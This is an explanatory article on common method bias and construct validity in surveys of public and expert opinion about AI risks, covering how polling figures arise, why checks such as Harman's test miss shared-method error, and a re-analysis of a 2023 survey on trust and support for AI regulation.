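# Common method bias and construct validity in surveys about AI risks and impacts

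## How a questionnaire turns answers into findings

Common method bias is error in the estimated relationship between two things, caused by measuring both in the same way, most often by asking one person about both in one questionnaire. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed both ideas in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability. These ideas matter for artificial intelligence because much of what governments, companies and newspapers report about its risks and effects comes from surveys of the public, AI researchers, and workers and managers whose firms use AI. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that US government strategy documents on AI often cite survey results, and that surveys have also influenced British AI policy and the plans of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

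In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of US adults said they were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The sample was 1,202 adults interviewed from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

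The 73% figure holds for Americans only if the 1,202 respondents resemble the rest of the adult population and their answers reflect concern about human survival rather than some vaguer unease. A stronger claim, such as that people support AI safety rules because they fear extinction, requires more assumptions. The same respondents also said whether they trust the leaders of AI companies (24% have a lot of trust or some) and whether they support independent safety standards (86% do). Anyone who links those answers to the 73% has to assume that the link comes from the attitudes themselves and would remain if each answer had come from a separate source.

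### What a question measures

Concern is a construct, so researchers cannot observe it directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In the paper's example, scores on a test X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that high values of one thing tend to go with neither high nor low values of the other.) Researchers can report that X predicts sweating without interpreting the 0.50, but they need to defend the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition.

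Deciding whether X measures anxiety or ambition requires other evidence. In Cronbach and Meehl's imagined case, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. We would expect a different pattern if X measured ambition, so the anxiety interpretation becomes more plausible. Construct validity in this sense depends on how well a whole set of results fits an interpretation, so a researcher can't establish it by reading the question and finding it sensible.

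*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) summarizes a Quinnipiac result as 73% of Americans believing there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The question, which it quotes, was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The summary is close, but concern and belief are different constructs. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can honestly be somewhat concerned, and "could potentially" makes that answer easy to give. Some respondents may also have been thinking of human misuse. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

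A question about likelihood gets a much lower percentage than one about concern. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% named AI among their two most important issues. The questions about concern and likelihood measure different things, and the 46-point gap between them is unlikely to be explained by the polls covering somewhat different populations a few months apart. In the title, "don't care" means leaving AI out of the top two issues, which would include a voter who worries about rent, health care and AI, in that order.

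Survey constructs can also be too alike, so researchers look for discriminant validity, which is evidence that two measures with different names capture different things. The term comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Their example is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936 alongside a test of mental alertness. Three parts of the social intelligence test correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but each correlated 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of the mental alertness test that used the same kind of task, such as memory or vocabulary. The data therefore provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. An AI survey would have the same problem if "trust in AI" and "perceived usefulness of AI" correlated with each other about as strongly as the questions within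 each scale do. A finding that trust leads to perceived usefulness would then reflect a general liking for AI that both scales measure.

### Who answers

In a probability sample, researchers draw respondents at random, so each member of the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) explains in the notes to an earlier poll from the same year that the survey company Dynata generates random landline and mobile numbers, which live interviewers call in English or Spanish. Known chances of selection make a margin of error meaningful. For a simple random sample of 1,202 people and a share near one half, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,202), or 2.8 percentage points. Quinnipiac's figure of 3.5 is larger, probably because pollsters weight their data, which reduces precision. Weighting counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the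 population on traits like age and education.

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. Nobody knows the chance that a given adult will be in it, so the margin-of-error formula has no basis there. Roser leaves such polls out, citing one that found 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. The Pew Research Center found 3% when it put the same question to its randomly recruited panel. Many AI polls use web panels, which are usually opt-in. One is *AI Toplines* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group. It covers 1,007 likely voters, weighted by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether they passed attention checks. This weighting balances the sample on those traits, but not on whatever leads people to join a survey panel. If people who join are more enthusiastic about technology than others, or more bored,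 the results will reflect that.

In a purposive sample, the researcher picks respondents because they fit a description, such as managers at firms that have adopted AI or specialists in AI governance. This can be a sensible way to learn what informed people think. A percentage from such a sample describes the people the researcher invited and has no margin of error for any wider group.

Random selection doesn't protect a poll from non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not. Its size follows from simple arithmetic:

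bias = share who did not answer × (figure among those who answered − figure among those who did not)

In an invented example, 5% of the people selected for a phone poll take part. If 73% of them are concerned about extinction, against 63% of the rest, the true figure is 63.5% and the poll is 9.5 points too high. That error is nearly three times Quinnipiac's stated margin, which covers only random sampling error. Weighting removes some of the error, to the extent that the pollster measures the traits behind non-response.

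Calling a sample "representative" does little to show how it was recruited. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, write that they collected their data online from "representative research panels" in each country, which could describe either randomly recruited panels or opt-in panels with quotas for age and sex. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI and found that 14 claimed representative samples, with no consistent meaning for the term. They also cite nationally representative British surveys that measured smoking among Bangladeshi women. One survey put the rate at 1% and another at 6%, although the surveys did not differ in this way for the European majority.

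### Why one person's answers hang together

Even with a perfect sample and questions that measure roughly what they should, a single-source study, in which the same person reports both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, can find relationships that aren't there. Much survey research on AI is single-source and also cross-sectional, meaning that it measures everything on one occasion with a one-time questionnaire.

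Campbell and Fiske called every test a "trait-method unit", a term researchers still use, because a score reflects both the trait the test is meant to measure and the procedure for measuring it. In 1920, E. L. Thorndike had already noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. He thought this unreasonable and attributed it to a halo, a general impression that influences every specific judgement.

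To tell whether a correlation comes from the traits or from the method, researchers need to measure several traits by several methods. Campbell and Fiske found an example in a 1934 study of schoolchildren. When classmates rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, the ratings of these different traits correlated 0.63 to 0.78. The researchers also measured the four traits with a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with courtesy on the test, and the correlations for the other three traits were 0.10 to 0.16. Ratings of different traits by the same method were therefore much more strongly correlated than measurements of the same trait by different methods. Someone who saw only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

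Common method variance is variation that several measures share because of how they were measured. Common method bias is the resulting error, in either direction, in an estimated relationship. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2023) catalogues its sources. One is that people like their answers to be consistent. Someone who has just told an interviewer that AI might end humanity will find it awkward to oppose safety standards a minute later, even if they would have opposed the standards if asked about them alone. Another is that people have assumptions about which traits go together. Studies of leadership suggest that respondents expect charismatic leaders to be effective, and so rate leaders they find charismatic as effective even when those leaders are not. An employee who assumes that modern tools make a firm productive may similarly report high AI use and high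 productivity without having noticed any gain.

A person's cheerful or gloomy mood also tends to affect every answer, as does acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a study in which acquiescence and four other answering styles, such as always choosing the extremes or the midpoint, accounted for 27% of the variation in the size of the correlations between 14 constructs from consumer research.

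The layout of the questionnaire also affects the correlations between answers. In another study they cite, the correlation between items on unrelated subjects rose from 0.04 to 0.09 when the items stood next to each other instead of six items apart. The surrounding questions had a larger effect elsewhere. The correlation between how favourable people found an outcome and how fair they found it was 0.10 among positively worded items and 0.50 among negatively worded ones. A survey that begins with ten harms of AI and then asks about trust and regulation may well have a similar problem.

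The evidence on similar answer scales is mixed. Studies of helpful behaviour at work and job evaluations found that the relationship between the two was 39% larger when both scales had the same number of answer points. Two investigations found no detectable difference when both scales used the same general format, such as agreement for both rather than agreement for one and frequency for the other. Measuring everything at one sitting probably strengthens most of these influences. *Common method biases in behavioral research* (2003) explained that earlier answers are then still in short-term memory when respondents reach the later questions.

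### The arithmetic of a shared method

A simple model turns all this into numbers. Treat each answer as the sum of a construct part, a method part and random noise, all unrelated to one another, and scale the answers so that their total variance is 1. When two answers come from the same person, their construct parts correlate as strongly as the two constructs really do. Their method parts may correlate too. The noise in one answer has nothing to do with the noise in the other and contributes nothing. If both questions have the same make-up, it follows that

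observed correlation = (construct share × true correlation) + shared method variance

Podsakoff and colleagues give average shares of 41% construct and 24% method, from seven earlier syntheses of research mainly in psychology and business. In the extreme case where the method part is entirely common to the two answers, the formula becomes 0.41 × true correlation + 0.24. Two unrelated constructs then appear to correlate at 0.24. A true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.36, and one of 0.60 appears as 0.49.

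| True correlation | Method part fully shared | Method parts correlate 0.5 | Method parts unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

With a fully shared method, then, a questionnaire overstates weak relationships and understates strong ones. The two errors balance where the true correlation equals 0.24 / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.41. (The near match with the 41% construct share is a coincidence.) Strong relationships are understated because noise and the rest of the non-construct variance shrink the true correlation in proportion to its size. Sharing adds 0.24 in every row, as a comparison of the table's second and last columns shows, but at 0.60 the shrinkage is larger than the addition.

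According to Podsakoff and colleagues, the method by itself raises the correlation between two measures when the method parts of their scores correlate more strongly than the measures would without method effects, and lowers it when those parts correlate less strongly. For a true correlation of 0.60 and the average shares, the threshold is 0.41 × 0.60 / 0.76, or 0.32. Method parts that correlate below 0.32 would therefore make the relationship look weaker than noise alone would.

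In the AI literature, the most worrying case is a true correlation of zero, because a typical paper tests whether one attitude "significantly predicts" another. The median sample in the review by Tahaei and colleagues was 607 people. At that size, the standard error of a zero correlation is about 0.04, so a wholly spurious correlation of 0.24 is about six standard errors from zero and passes any conventional significance test. A larger sample would shrink the standard error without removing the bias, making the wrong result look more certain.

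The shared part can lower a correlation as well as raise it. Acquiescence increases agreement with both "I trust AI" and "AI is dangerous", which adds 0.24 to their correlation and can turn a modest negative relationship positive, as in the table's first row. Gloom lowers the first answer and raises the second, which subtracts 0.24 in the model. Both may affect the same questionnaire, so even the direction of the error is often uncertain.

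These figures all use average shares, but the formula also allows each measure its own. The construct share is then the square root of the product of the two measures' construct shares, and the method term is calculated the same way. If one measure has no method variance, the method term is zero, however much method variance the other has. A correlation between a computer log of AI use and self-reported productivity therefore avoids this particular inflation, which is why many remedies start from a second source of data.

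### Levels and relations

Surveys support two kinds of claim. "73% are concerned" is a claim about a level, meaning how many people or how much of something. "Trust predicts support for regulation" is a claim about how two things are related across people. A flaw in a survey can invalidate one kind of claim without affecting the other.

If every respondent marks half a point too high on a five-point scale, the averages are wrong but the correlations don't change. Errors that differ between respondents can inflate a correlation even when the averages are right, as when half the respondents mark one point too high on both of two questions and the other half mark one point too low. Common method bias in the strict sense is this distortion of correlations, but its sources can also distort averages and percentages. Acquiescence, for example, raises both the percentage who agree with a statement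 and the correlation between statements.

Estimates of how common an opinion is go wrong mainly when the sample differs from the population or the question measures something other than what its label describes. Careless answering also matters, particularly for rare opinions. If 3% of people hold a belief and one respondent in ten clicks yes or no at random, the survey will report 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.7%. If 50% of people held the belief, the same carelessness would not change the result.

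It is easy to confuse a claim about a level with a claim about a relation, as two reports of one large trust study show. University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports a level: more than half of over 48,000 people in 47 countries were unwilling to trust AI. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* uses the same data to claim a relation, that the 46% willing to trust AI "correlates with low levels of AI literacy". As support, it cites two more levels, the 39% who report some AI training and the 40% whose workplace has a policy on generative AI. These three percentages can't show a correlation, because they don't show whether the people with training are the ones who trust AI. An analyst could check that, but the result would be open to common method bias, since each respondent reported both. An employer's policy is also a doubtful measure of an employee's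 literacy.

Common method bias is less of a threat when a survey relates an attitude to a plain fact about the respondent. Roser reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans are more concerned than excited about AI. Party allegiance is also self-reported, but mood and the urge to agree probably have little influence on it, so the method term in the formula should be small.

An unrepresentative sample can distort the average level of an attitude more than its relation to another variable. A panel with too many AI enthusiasts, for example, may still show correctly that older members are warier. The relation can also be distorted, however, when selection depends on both variables being studied. Suppose a researcher invites only people who either use AI heavily or have spoken publicly about its dangers. Any light user in the sample must then be a public critic, so use and worry will correlate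 negatively there even if they are unrelated in the wider population. Neither a better questionnaire nor a larger sample will remove this error.

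## How large shared-method error is and whether the usual tests catch it

The arithmetic above assumed that the method of asking accounts for about 24% of the variance in answers. For every single-source study of AI, it matters whether that figure is right and whether the statistical checks researchers run on their own data would detect an error that large.

### Where the 24% comes from

The figure comes from multitrait-multimethod studies, which use the same design as Campbell and Fiske's example of the schoolchildren. Suppose a company measures its employees' skill with AI and their enthusiasm for it, once by self-report and once by asking a colleague. If the true correlation between skill and enthusiasm is 0.30, the average shares apply and the two methods have nothing in common, the correlations will be:

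- 0.41 between self-reported skill and the colleague's rating of skill
- 0.36 between self-reported skill and self-reported enthusiasm
- 0.12 between self-reported skill and the colleague's rating of enthusiasm

The construct share is 0.41, because two ratings of one trait by unrelated methods have only the construct in common. The method share is 0.24, the difference between 0.36 and 0.12, and the remaining 0.35 is noise. Real analyses use more constructs and methods and fit one model to all the correlations at once.

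The seven analyses that Podsakoff and colleagues averaged date from 1987 to 2010. They put the method share at 18% to 32% and the construct share at 36% to 48%. Six of them re-analysed published sets of correlations, with one using only 6 sets and another 70. The 24% average for the method share gives all seven analyses equal weight.

The seventh covered 164 manufacturing plants, and three managers at each plant judged its market performance. The method share was 4% for price and 25% for product quality, presumably because managers can look up a price but have to form an opinion about quality. Most questions about AI attitudes are closer to the quality question, so 24% seems a fair starting point for them. It would be too high for a question about whether someone has a paid chatbot subscription.

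Method variance can also make a scale look better than it is. Researchers often look for an average variance extracted above 0.50, meaning that one underlying factor explains, on average, more than half of the variance in the scale's questions. In an example from Podsakoff and colleagues, a scale reaches 0.65, but 0.24 of that is method variance, so the construct explains only 0.41, which is below the cutoff.

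### One source against two

Podsakoff and colleagues also estimated the effect on correlations directly. Using 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), they compared correlations in which the same source rated both variables with correlations in which different sources did. The review reports the results as percentages of inflation, but they are ratios, so "165%" means that the same-source correlation was 1.65 times the different-source one, or 65% larger.

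| Supposed cause and effect | Same-source correlation as a multiple of different-source | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Both favourable (job satisfaction, performance) | 1.65 | 1.09 to 2.18 |
| Favourable cause, unfavourable effect | 1.98 | 0.78 to 2.81 |
| Both unfavourable | 1.61 | 1.43 to 1.81 |
| Unfavourable cause, favourable effect (burnout, performance) | 2.51 | 1.01 to 3.48 |

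By these averages, a same-source correlation of 0.30 would correspond to a different-source correlation of about 0.19 when both constructs are unfavourable and 0.12 when an unfavourable cause is paired with a favourable effect. The ranges are wide, and in about a fifth of the comparisons in the second row, the same-source correlation was at least 22% smaller than the different-source one.

The ratios are largest for pairs that mix favourable and unfavourable constructs. Acquiescence weakens negative correlations and should have the opposite effect, so mood and the wish to appear consistent probably matter more in these data. Perceived risk and willingness to use AI are a mixed pair.

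If bias caused the whole gap and the true correlation were 0.30, the model from the previous section would fit these ratios when the method parts of two answers correlate at roughly 0.3 to 0.8. But two raters also disagree for reasons other than method bias. For example, suppose employees report their own AI use and productivity perfectly, and the two correlate at 0.40. Their supervisors see only part of the work, so the supervisors' productivity ratings correlate at 0.60 with actual productivity. The different-source correlation is then 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, and the ratio is 0.40 / 0.24 = 1.67 without any method bias.

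*Are You Asking the Correct Person* (2022) compares using such ratings to convicting a defendant on the word of an eyewitness who did not see the crime. Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological threat or myth?*, describe a subtler case. A personnel manager can say which policies a firm has, but job satisfaction may depend on the policies that employees know about and experience. Asking the manager about policies and the employees about satisfaction removes the shared source but measures a different construct. The same would be true of a firm's AI policy.

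The ratios could also be too low, because different sources can share errors, such as those caused by a firm's reputation for being good at everything. Another comparison uses the same respondents throughout, which avoids the problem of poorly informed observers. Across 236 correlations from 33 meta-analyses, measuring both things at the same time rather than at different times gave correlations 0.94 to 1.44 times as large, depending on the type of pair. This comparison doesn't isolate shared-method error either, because some of the difference must be real change between the two occasions, and a person's lasting habits of answering affect both measurements.

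### The case that it rarely matters

Some researchers think the problem is largely exaggerated. In *Method Variance as an Artifact in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work*, Spector (1987) examined multitrait-multimethod data, studies of acquiescence and of the wish to look good, and comparisons of self-reported absence with records. The paper found little evidence of bias and concluded that properly developed scales of this type resist it. In *Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?*, Spector (2006) proposed dropping the term common method variance and looking instead for the biases that arise when a particular construct is measured in a particular way.

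Bozionelos and Simmering point out that Spector's 1987 paper and two others drew three different conclusions from the same data sets. Spector checked whether correlations within one method differed significantly from correlations between methods, and concluded that the problem might be a myth. Williams and colleagues saw a clear danger because adding a method factor improved the fit of their model. Bagozzi and Yi's conclusion was in between. All three found some method variance, so their disagreement was about how much of it is enough to mislead anyone.

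Fuller, Simmering and colleagues (2016) used simulations in *Common methods variance detection in business research* to examine when method variance inflates correlations. As Bozionelos and Simmering summarize the results, scales with typical reliability (consistency among a scale's questions) produce inflated correlations only when method variance exceeds 60% of the total, far above the average estimates. The argument is that noise shrinks correlations, which usually offsets the inflation. Fuller and colleagues concluded that at typical levels method variance is not "a grave threat" to research findings.

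Unreliability does offset the inflation from shared method variance, but mainly for strong relationships, as the previous section's arithmetic showed. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2021), in *The biasing effect of common method variance*, showed algebraically that inflation is larger when the true correlation is low, and that unreliability does not always cancel it. Bozionelos and Simmering cite a median published correlation of 0.16 in human resources and related fields to argue that understated relationships are rare, but this figure also suggests that most relationships are in the range where inflation is likely.

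The 60% threshold is hard to reconcile with the simple model. For scales with 10% noise, a fully shared method inflates a true correlation of 0.16 once the method share exceeds about 2%. At 24%, the observed correlation would be 0.66 × 0.16 + 0.24, or 0.35. The discrepancy probably comes from how the simulation added method variance to the answers and what it counted as bias, so the 60% figure shouldn't serve as a general safety limit.

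The median correlation of 0.16 does support the sceptics. If every pair of survey answers shared the full 24%, unrelated constructs would correlate at 0.24, and a median as low as 0.16 would be surprising. So full sharing is unlikely to be typical, although the median also covers studies with different sources and plain facts such as age. Spector's reassurance applies only to well-developed scales. Questionnaires about AI often use new or hastily adapted ones, so it is less clear that they deserve the same confidence.

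### Harman's test

The most common check is Harman's single-factor test. Researchers put the answers to all the questions into a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations among them. If the first factor explains less than 50% of the variance, they report that common method bias is not a problem.

The variance model shows how a biased questionnaire passes. Take four scales of four questions each, where every answer is 41% construct, 24% fully shared method and 35% noise, and where the four constructs are completely unrelated. Two questions from the same scale correlate at 0.65, and two from different scales at 0.24. With such a regular pattern, the variance of the first factor (calculated as a principal component, as is usual) is the sum of one row of the correlation table:

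1 + (3 × 0.65) + (12 × 0.24) = 5.83

The first factor explains 36% of the variance in the 16 questions, so the questionnaire passes Harman's single-factor test, which usually has a cutoff of 50%. Averaging four questions into a scale removes some of the random noise but none of the shared-method error, so the scales correlate at 0.33, compared with 0.24 for single questions from different scales.

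| Scales of four questions | Method share | True correlation | First factor | Correlation between scales | Harman's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 0 | 49% | 0.33 | Pass |
| 4 | 24% | 0 | 36% | 0.33 | Pass |
| 8 | 24% | 0 | 30% | 0.33 | Pass |
| 4 | 0% | 0.80 | 57% | 0.71 | Fail |

Adding scales makes the result look safer without changing the bias. The questionnaire with four scales would fail only if the method share exceeded 38%, which is higher than any of the seven estimates. At that share, the unrelated scales would correlate at 0.45. The last row shows the opposite error. That questionnaire has no method variance and a construct share of 65%, but it fails because its constructs are closely related.

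Simulations have found the same weaknesses. Huynh and Chin (2026) report in *Zombie Diagnostic Tests that Refuse to Die* that the test's result depends on the reliability of the questions, the strength of the correlations and the number of constructs, not just on method variance. Aguirre-Urreta and Hu (2019) found in *Detecting common method bias* that the test has limited effectiveness and may give researchers "a false sense of security". Podsakoff and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using it.

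Bozionelos and Simmering disagree in part. They cite a finding by Fuller and colleagues that the test often raises false alarms and has a reasonable chance of detecting bias that is present, and infer that readers can probably trust the thousands of papers that passed. The table suggests that Fuller and colleagues' simulation favoured the test because it counted bias as present only at very high levels of method variance, where the first factor does exceed 50%. The test misses the moderate levels that the multitrait-multimethod studies found.

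### Variance inflation factors

A newer check comes from studies that use partial least squares, a technique for estimating a network of relationships between constructs. Researchers predict each construct's score from all the others and calculate its variance inflation factor (VIF):

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the score's variance that the other scores explain. Kock (2015), in *Common method bias in PLS-SEM*, sets the limit at 3.3 and says that if no VIF is higher, "the model can be considered free of common method bias". Kock also develops WarpPLS, the software that automates the test.

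Kock simulated a questionnaire with 300 respondents and three constructs, each measured with six questions. One version had no method variance, and in the contaminated version the method share was 36%. Contamination raised all three estimated effects, by 22% to 40%. The contaminated scales still passed the standard checks of convergent and discriminant validity, and their questions appeared to measure the constructs better than the uncontaminated ones. The three variance inflation factors (VIFs) were 2.62, 2.35 and 3.72, so only one exceeded the limit.

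One simulated sample can't show how often the check fails, and the conditions in this one made the bias easier to detect. The method share was higher than any of the seven estimates, and the constructs were already strongly related. If they had been unrelated, the same 36% method share would have produced correlations of about 0.41 between the scales and VIFs of about 1.3. The questionnaire with four unrelated scales and a 24% method share has VIFs of 1.24. With only two constructs, a VIF of 3.3 requires a correlation of about 0.83, so any smaller correlation passes even if it is entirely spurious.

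### The unmeasured method factor

Another check adds a hidden "method" factor to the model, alongside the factors for the constructs, and lets it influence every question. If the larger model fits the data significantly better, the researcher concludes that method variance is present and then checks whether the relationships between constructs still hold. This requires no advance planning or extra questions, because the method factor has no measure of its own.

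When the method affects every question equally, no test based only on the correlations between questions can tell bias from a real relationship. In the example with four scales, the model with unrelated constructs and a 24% method share implies correlations of 0.65 within scales and 0.24 between them. A model with no method variance, a 65% construct share and constructs that correlate at 0.37 implies the same correlations, since 0.65 × 0.37 ≈ 0.24. Both models fit perfectly, so adding a method factor does not improve the fit, and the researcher reports no method variance. When the method affects some questions more than others, the data contain some information about it, but the hidden factor may still absorb a real general attitude.

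Richardson, Simmering and Sturman tested the approach by simulation in 2009. According to Bozionelos and Simmering, it correctly identified whether method variance was present 41% of the time, worse than a coin toss. In *Assessing Common Method Bias* (2012), Chin, Thatcher and Wright examined the version for partial least squares, which 76 studies had used since 2007, and found that it neither detects nor controls for the bias. In *A New Perspective on Method Variance* (2019), Spector, Rosen and colleagues found that when there are several sources of method variance, modelling them as a single factor can give worse results than ignoring them.

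### The marker variable

A marker variable adds some outside information. The researcher includes a question that in theory has nothing to do with the constructs, so that any correlation between it and the other questions should come from the method. The original version, by Lindell and Whitney in 2001, takes the smallest correlation between the marker and any of the study's main variables and uses it to correct the others:

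corrected correlation = (observed correlation − marker correlation) / (1 − marker correlation)

The formula comes from the earlier model without the noise. If answers reflected only the construct and a fully shared method effect, the observed correlation would be (1 − method share) × true correlation + method share, which can be solved for the true correlation.

Suppose two unrelated questions correlate at 0.24 because of their shared method. A perfect marker, which shares all of that method, also correlates at 0.24 with them, so the corrected correlation is zero. A poor marker that correlates at only 0.05 with them gives a corrected correlation of (0.24 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.20. In a sample of 607, that is still about five standard errors from zero, so a researcher can report that the finding remained significant after the correction. Year of birth would be a poor marker of this kind because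 mood and acquiescence hardly affect it.

The correction can also make a good estimate worse. With the average shares, a true correlation of 0.60 appears as 0.49. Correcting with the perfect marker lowers it to (0.49 − 0.24) / 0.76, or about 0.32, because the formula removes the inflation from the shared method but not the shrinkage from noise. In the 2009 simulation, none of the corrections gave more accurate estimates than leaving the data uncorrected, and the errors were worst when the true relationship was not zero.

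Markers did better at detection. The simple version was right 69% of the time, and a more elaborate version based on factor analysis was right 73% of the time, or 84% with ideal markers. An ideal marker is chosen in advance, is theoretically unrelated to the constructs, and resembles the other questions in content and format. *Ideal, Nonideal, and No-Marker Variables* (Williams and O'Boyle, 2015) defends the factor-analytic version and states in its subtitle that it "works when it matters". *Marker Variable Choice, Reporting, and Interpretation* (Simmering, Fuller and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 398 articles and 41 dissertations that used markers and found that researchers did not report enough about how they chose them.

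Even an ideal marker misses some of the bias. Podsakoff and colleagues note that people's assumptions about which things go together, and their wish to be consistent, apply to particular pairs of questions. Someone who thinks that useful tools must be trustworthy will link usefulness and trust in their answers, but that belief won't affect a marker question about satisfaction with local parks. Among statistical approaches, they prefer measuring a suspected cause directly, for example with a scale for acquiescence or mood, and controlling for it. This works only for causes the researcher thought of and measured well.

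### What a pass is worth

Authors almost never report failing these checks. Bozionelos and Simmering reviewed 1,710 studies based on survey or other perceptual data in six management journals from 2010 to 2019. Of the 606 checks in these studies, 64% were versions of Harman's test and 17% used the unmeasured method factor. Researchers concluded in two cases that their results were biased, and in one of these the correction changed a coefficient from 0.073 to 0.072. Huynh and Chin found "not a single instance" of Harman's test detecting method variance in information systems research.

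Bozionelos and Simmering suggest that this record arises either because the checks are too weak or because there is very little bias to find. They consider the second explanation plausible, but acknowledge that authors may not submit papers that fail the checks and that journals may reject them. Podsakoff and colleagues reply that the conclusion is unfounded because it relies on methods that don't work.

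The reply is stronger, and part of the evidence for it comes from the sceptics' side, since Simmering co-wrote both the 2022 review and the 2009 simulation. In the review, checks detected method variance in 14 of the 151 studies (9%) that had taken precautions in their design, such as using several sources, and in 31 of the 315 (10%) that had not. If precautions reduce method variance and the checks can detect it, the difference should have been larger. The result could mean that there was no problem to prevent, or that the checks respond to something else.

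Passing a weak check is only slight evidence that a questionnaire is unbiased. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of biased questionnaires pass and 97% of unbiased ones do. A reader who put the chance of bias at 50% should lower it to 49.5% after a pass.

A failed test is also ambiguous. Pyae (2026), in *AI-Automation Tooling in Computer Engineering Education*, surveyed 103 students in Thailand after workshops on building automated workflows. The questionnaire had 12 statements, two for each of six constructs, including expected usefulness, enjoyment and the quality of the tool's output. The first factor explained 73.1% of the variance. Pyae suggests either that the students had one general attitude to the tools or that the method of asking had inflated the correlations, and writes that any correlation "should therefore be read as an upper-bound estimate of the true covariance".

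This is more candid than the usual reassurance, but measurement noise can make even these correlations too low. Enjoyment and output quality correlated at 0.77. The standard correction for noise divides that by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities (0.85 and 0.77), which raises it to about 0.95. At that level, the two scales could hardly be measuring separate things. Harman's test can't distinguish whether the cause is a single attitude or a shared method.

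A more informative approach is to estimate how much of a published correlation would remain under different assumptions. For two four-question scales with the average shares and an observed correlation of 0.45, the true correlation is about 0.22 if the method parts are fully shared, 0.52 if they correlate at 0.5, and 0.81 if they are unrelated. An observed correlation of 0.30 could be entirely spurious, because fully shared method parts alone would make the scales correlate at 0.33. For an observed correlation of 0.60, the estimate with full sharing is 0.49, and even a method share of 32%, the highest of the seven estimates, would by itself produce a correlation of only about 0.40.

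## One-time questionnaires on trust, perceived risk and support for regulation

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether trust and perceived risk predict Americans' support for restricting AI. It includes enough of the correlations for a reader to redo the analysis under different assumptions about shared method. The abstract reports that people who trust government more, and people who see more risk in AI, are more supportive of regulation. The finding about risk holds up fairly well, but the finding about trust depends on which other questions the analysis includes. In the raw correlations, people who trust government more tend to support regulation less.

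The data come from a 2023 supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, runs every year or two. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) recruited 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 through Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other commercial panels. They matched the sample to the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. They call it nationally representative on the basis of this matching, not random selection. Each respondent answered all the questions used in the analysis in one sitting.

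### What the questions asked

The perceived risk scale averages each respondent's ratings of four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One is "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The other three are that robots or AIs may be harmful to the respondent, to people in the USA and to future generations.

Bullock and colleagues measured support for regulation with two scales. The scale for slowing AI development combines a statement supporting public campaigns to slow it, a statement supporting government regulation that slows it, and a reverse-scored statement opposing such regulation. The scale for bans combines statements in favour of banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such systems, and the development of sentience in AI.

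The trust measures are more mixed. Trust in AI is the average rating of four statements of the form "I trust chatbots". Trust in companies uses a slider for how far respondents trusted companies as one "part" of AI systems, plus two yes, no or not sure questions about whether AI's creators put safety over profits and whether they can control all versions of an AI. Trust in government uses the same slider for governments, plus two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules. Bullock and colleagues recognised that these last two questions are about power more than trust, so they repeated the analysis with the slider alone.

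| Measure | Questions | Reliability | Correlation with support for slowing AI | Correlation with support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 4 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Trust in government, slider only | 1 | – | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Trust in government, three questions | 3 | 0.64 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Trust in companies | 3 | 0.76 | −0.41 | −0.26 |
| Trust in AI | 4 | 0.90 | −0.46 | −0.38 |
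| Support for slowing AI | 3 | 0.77 | – | 0.64 |
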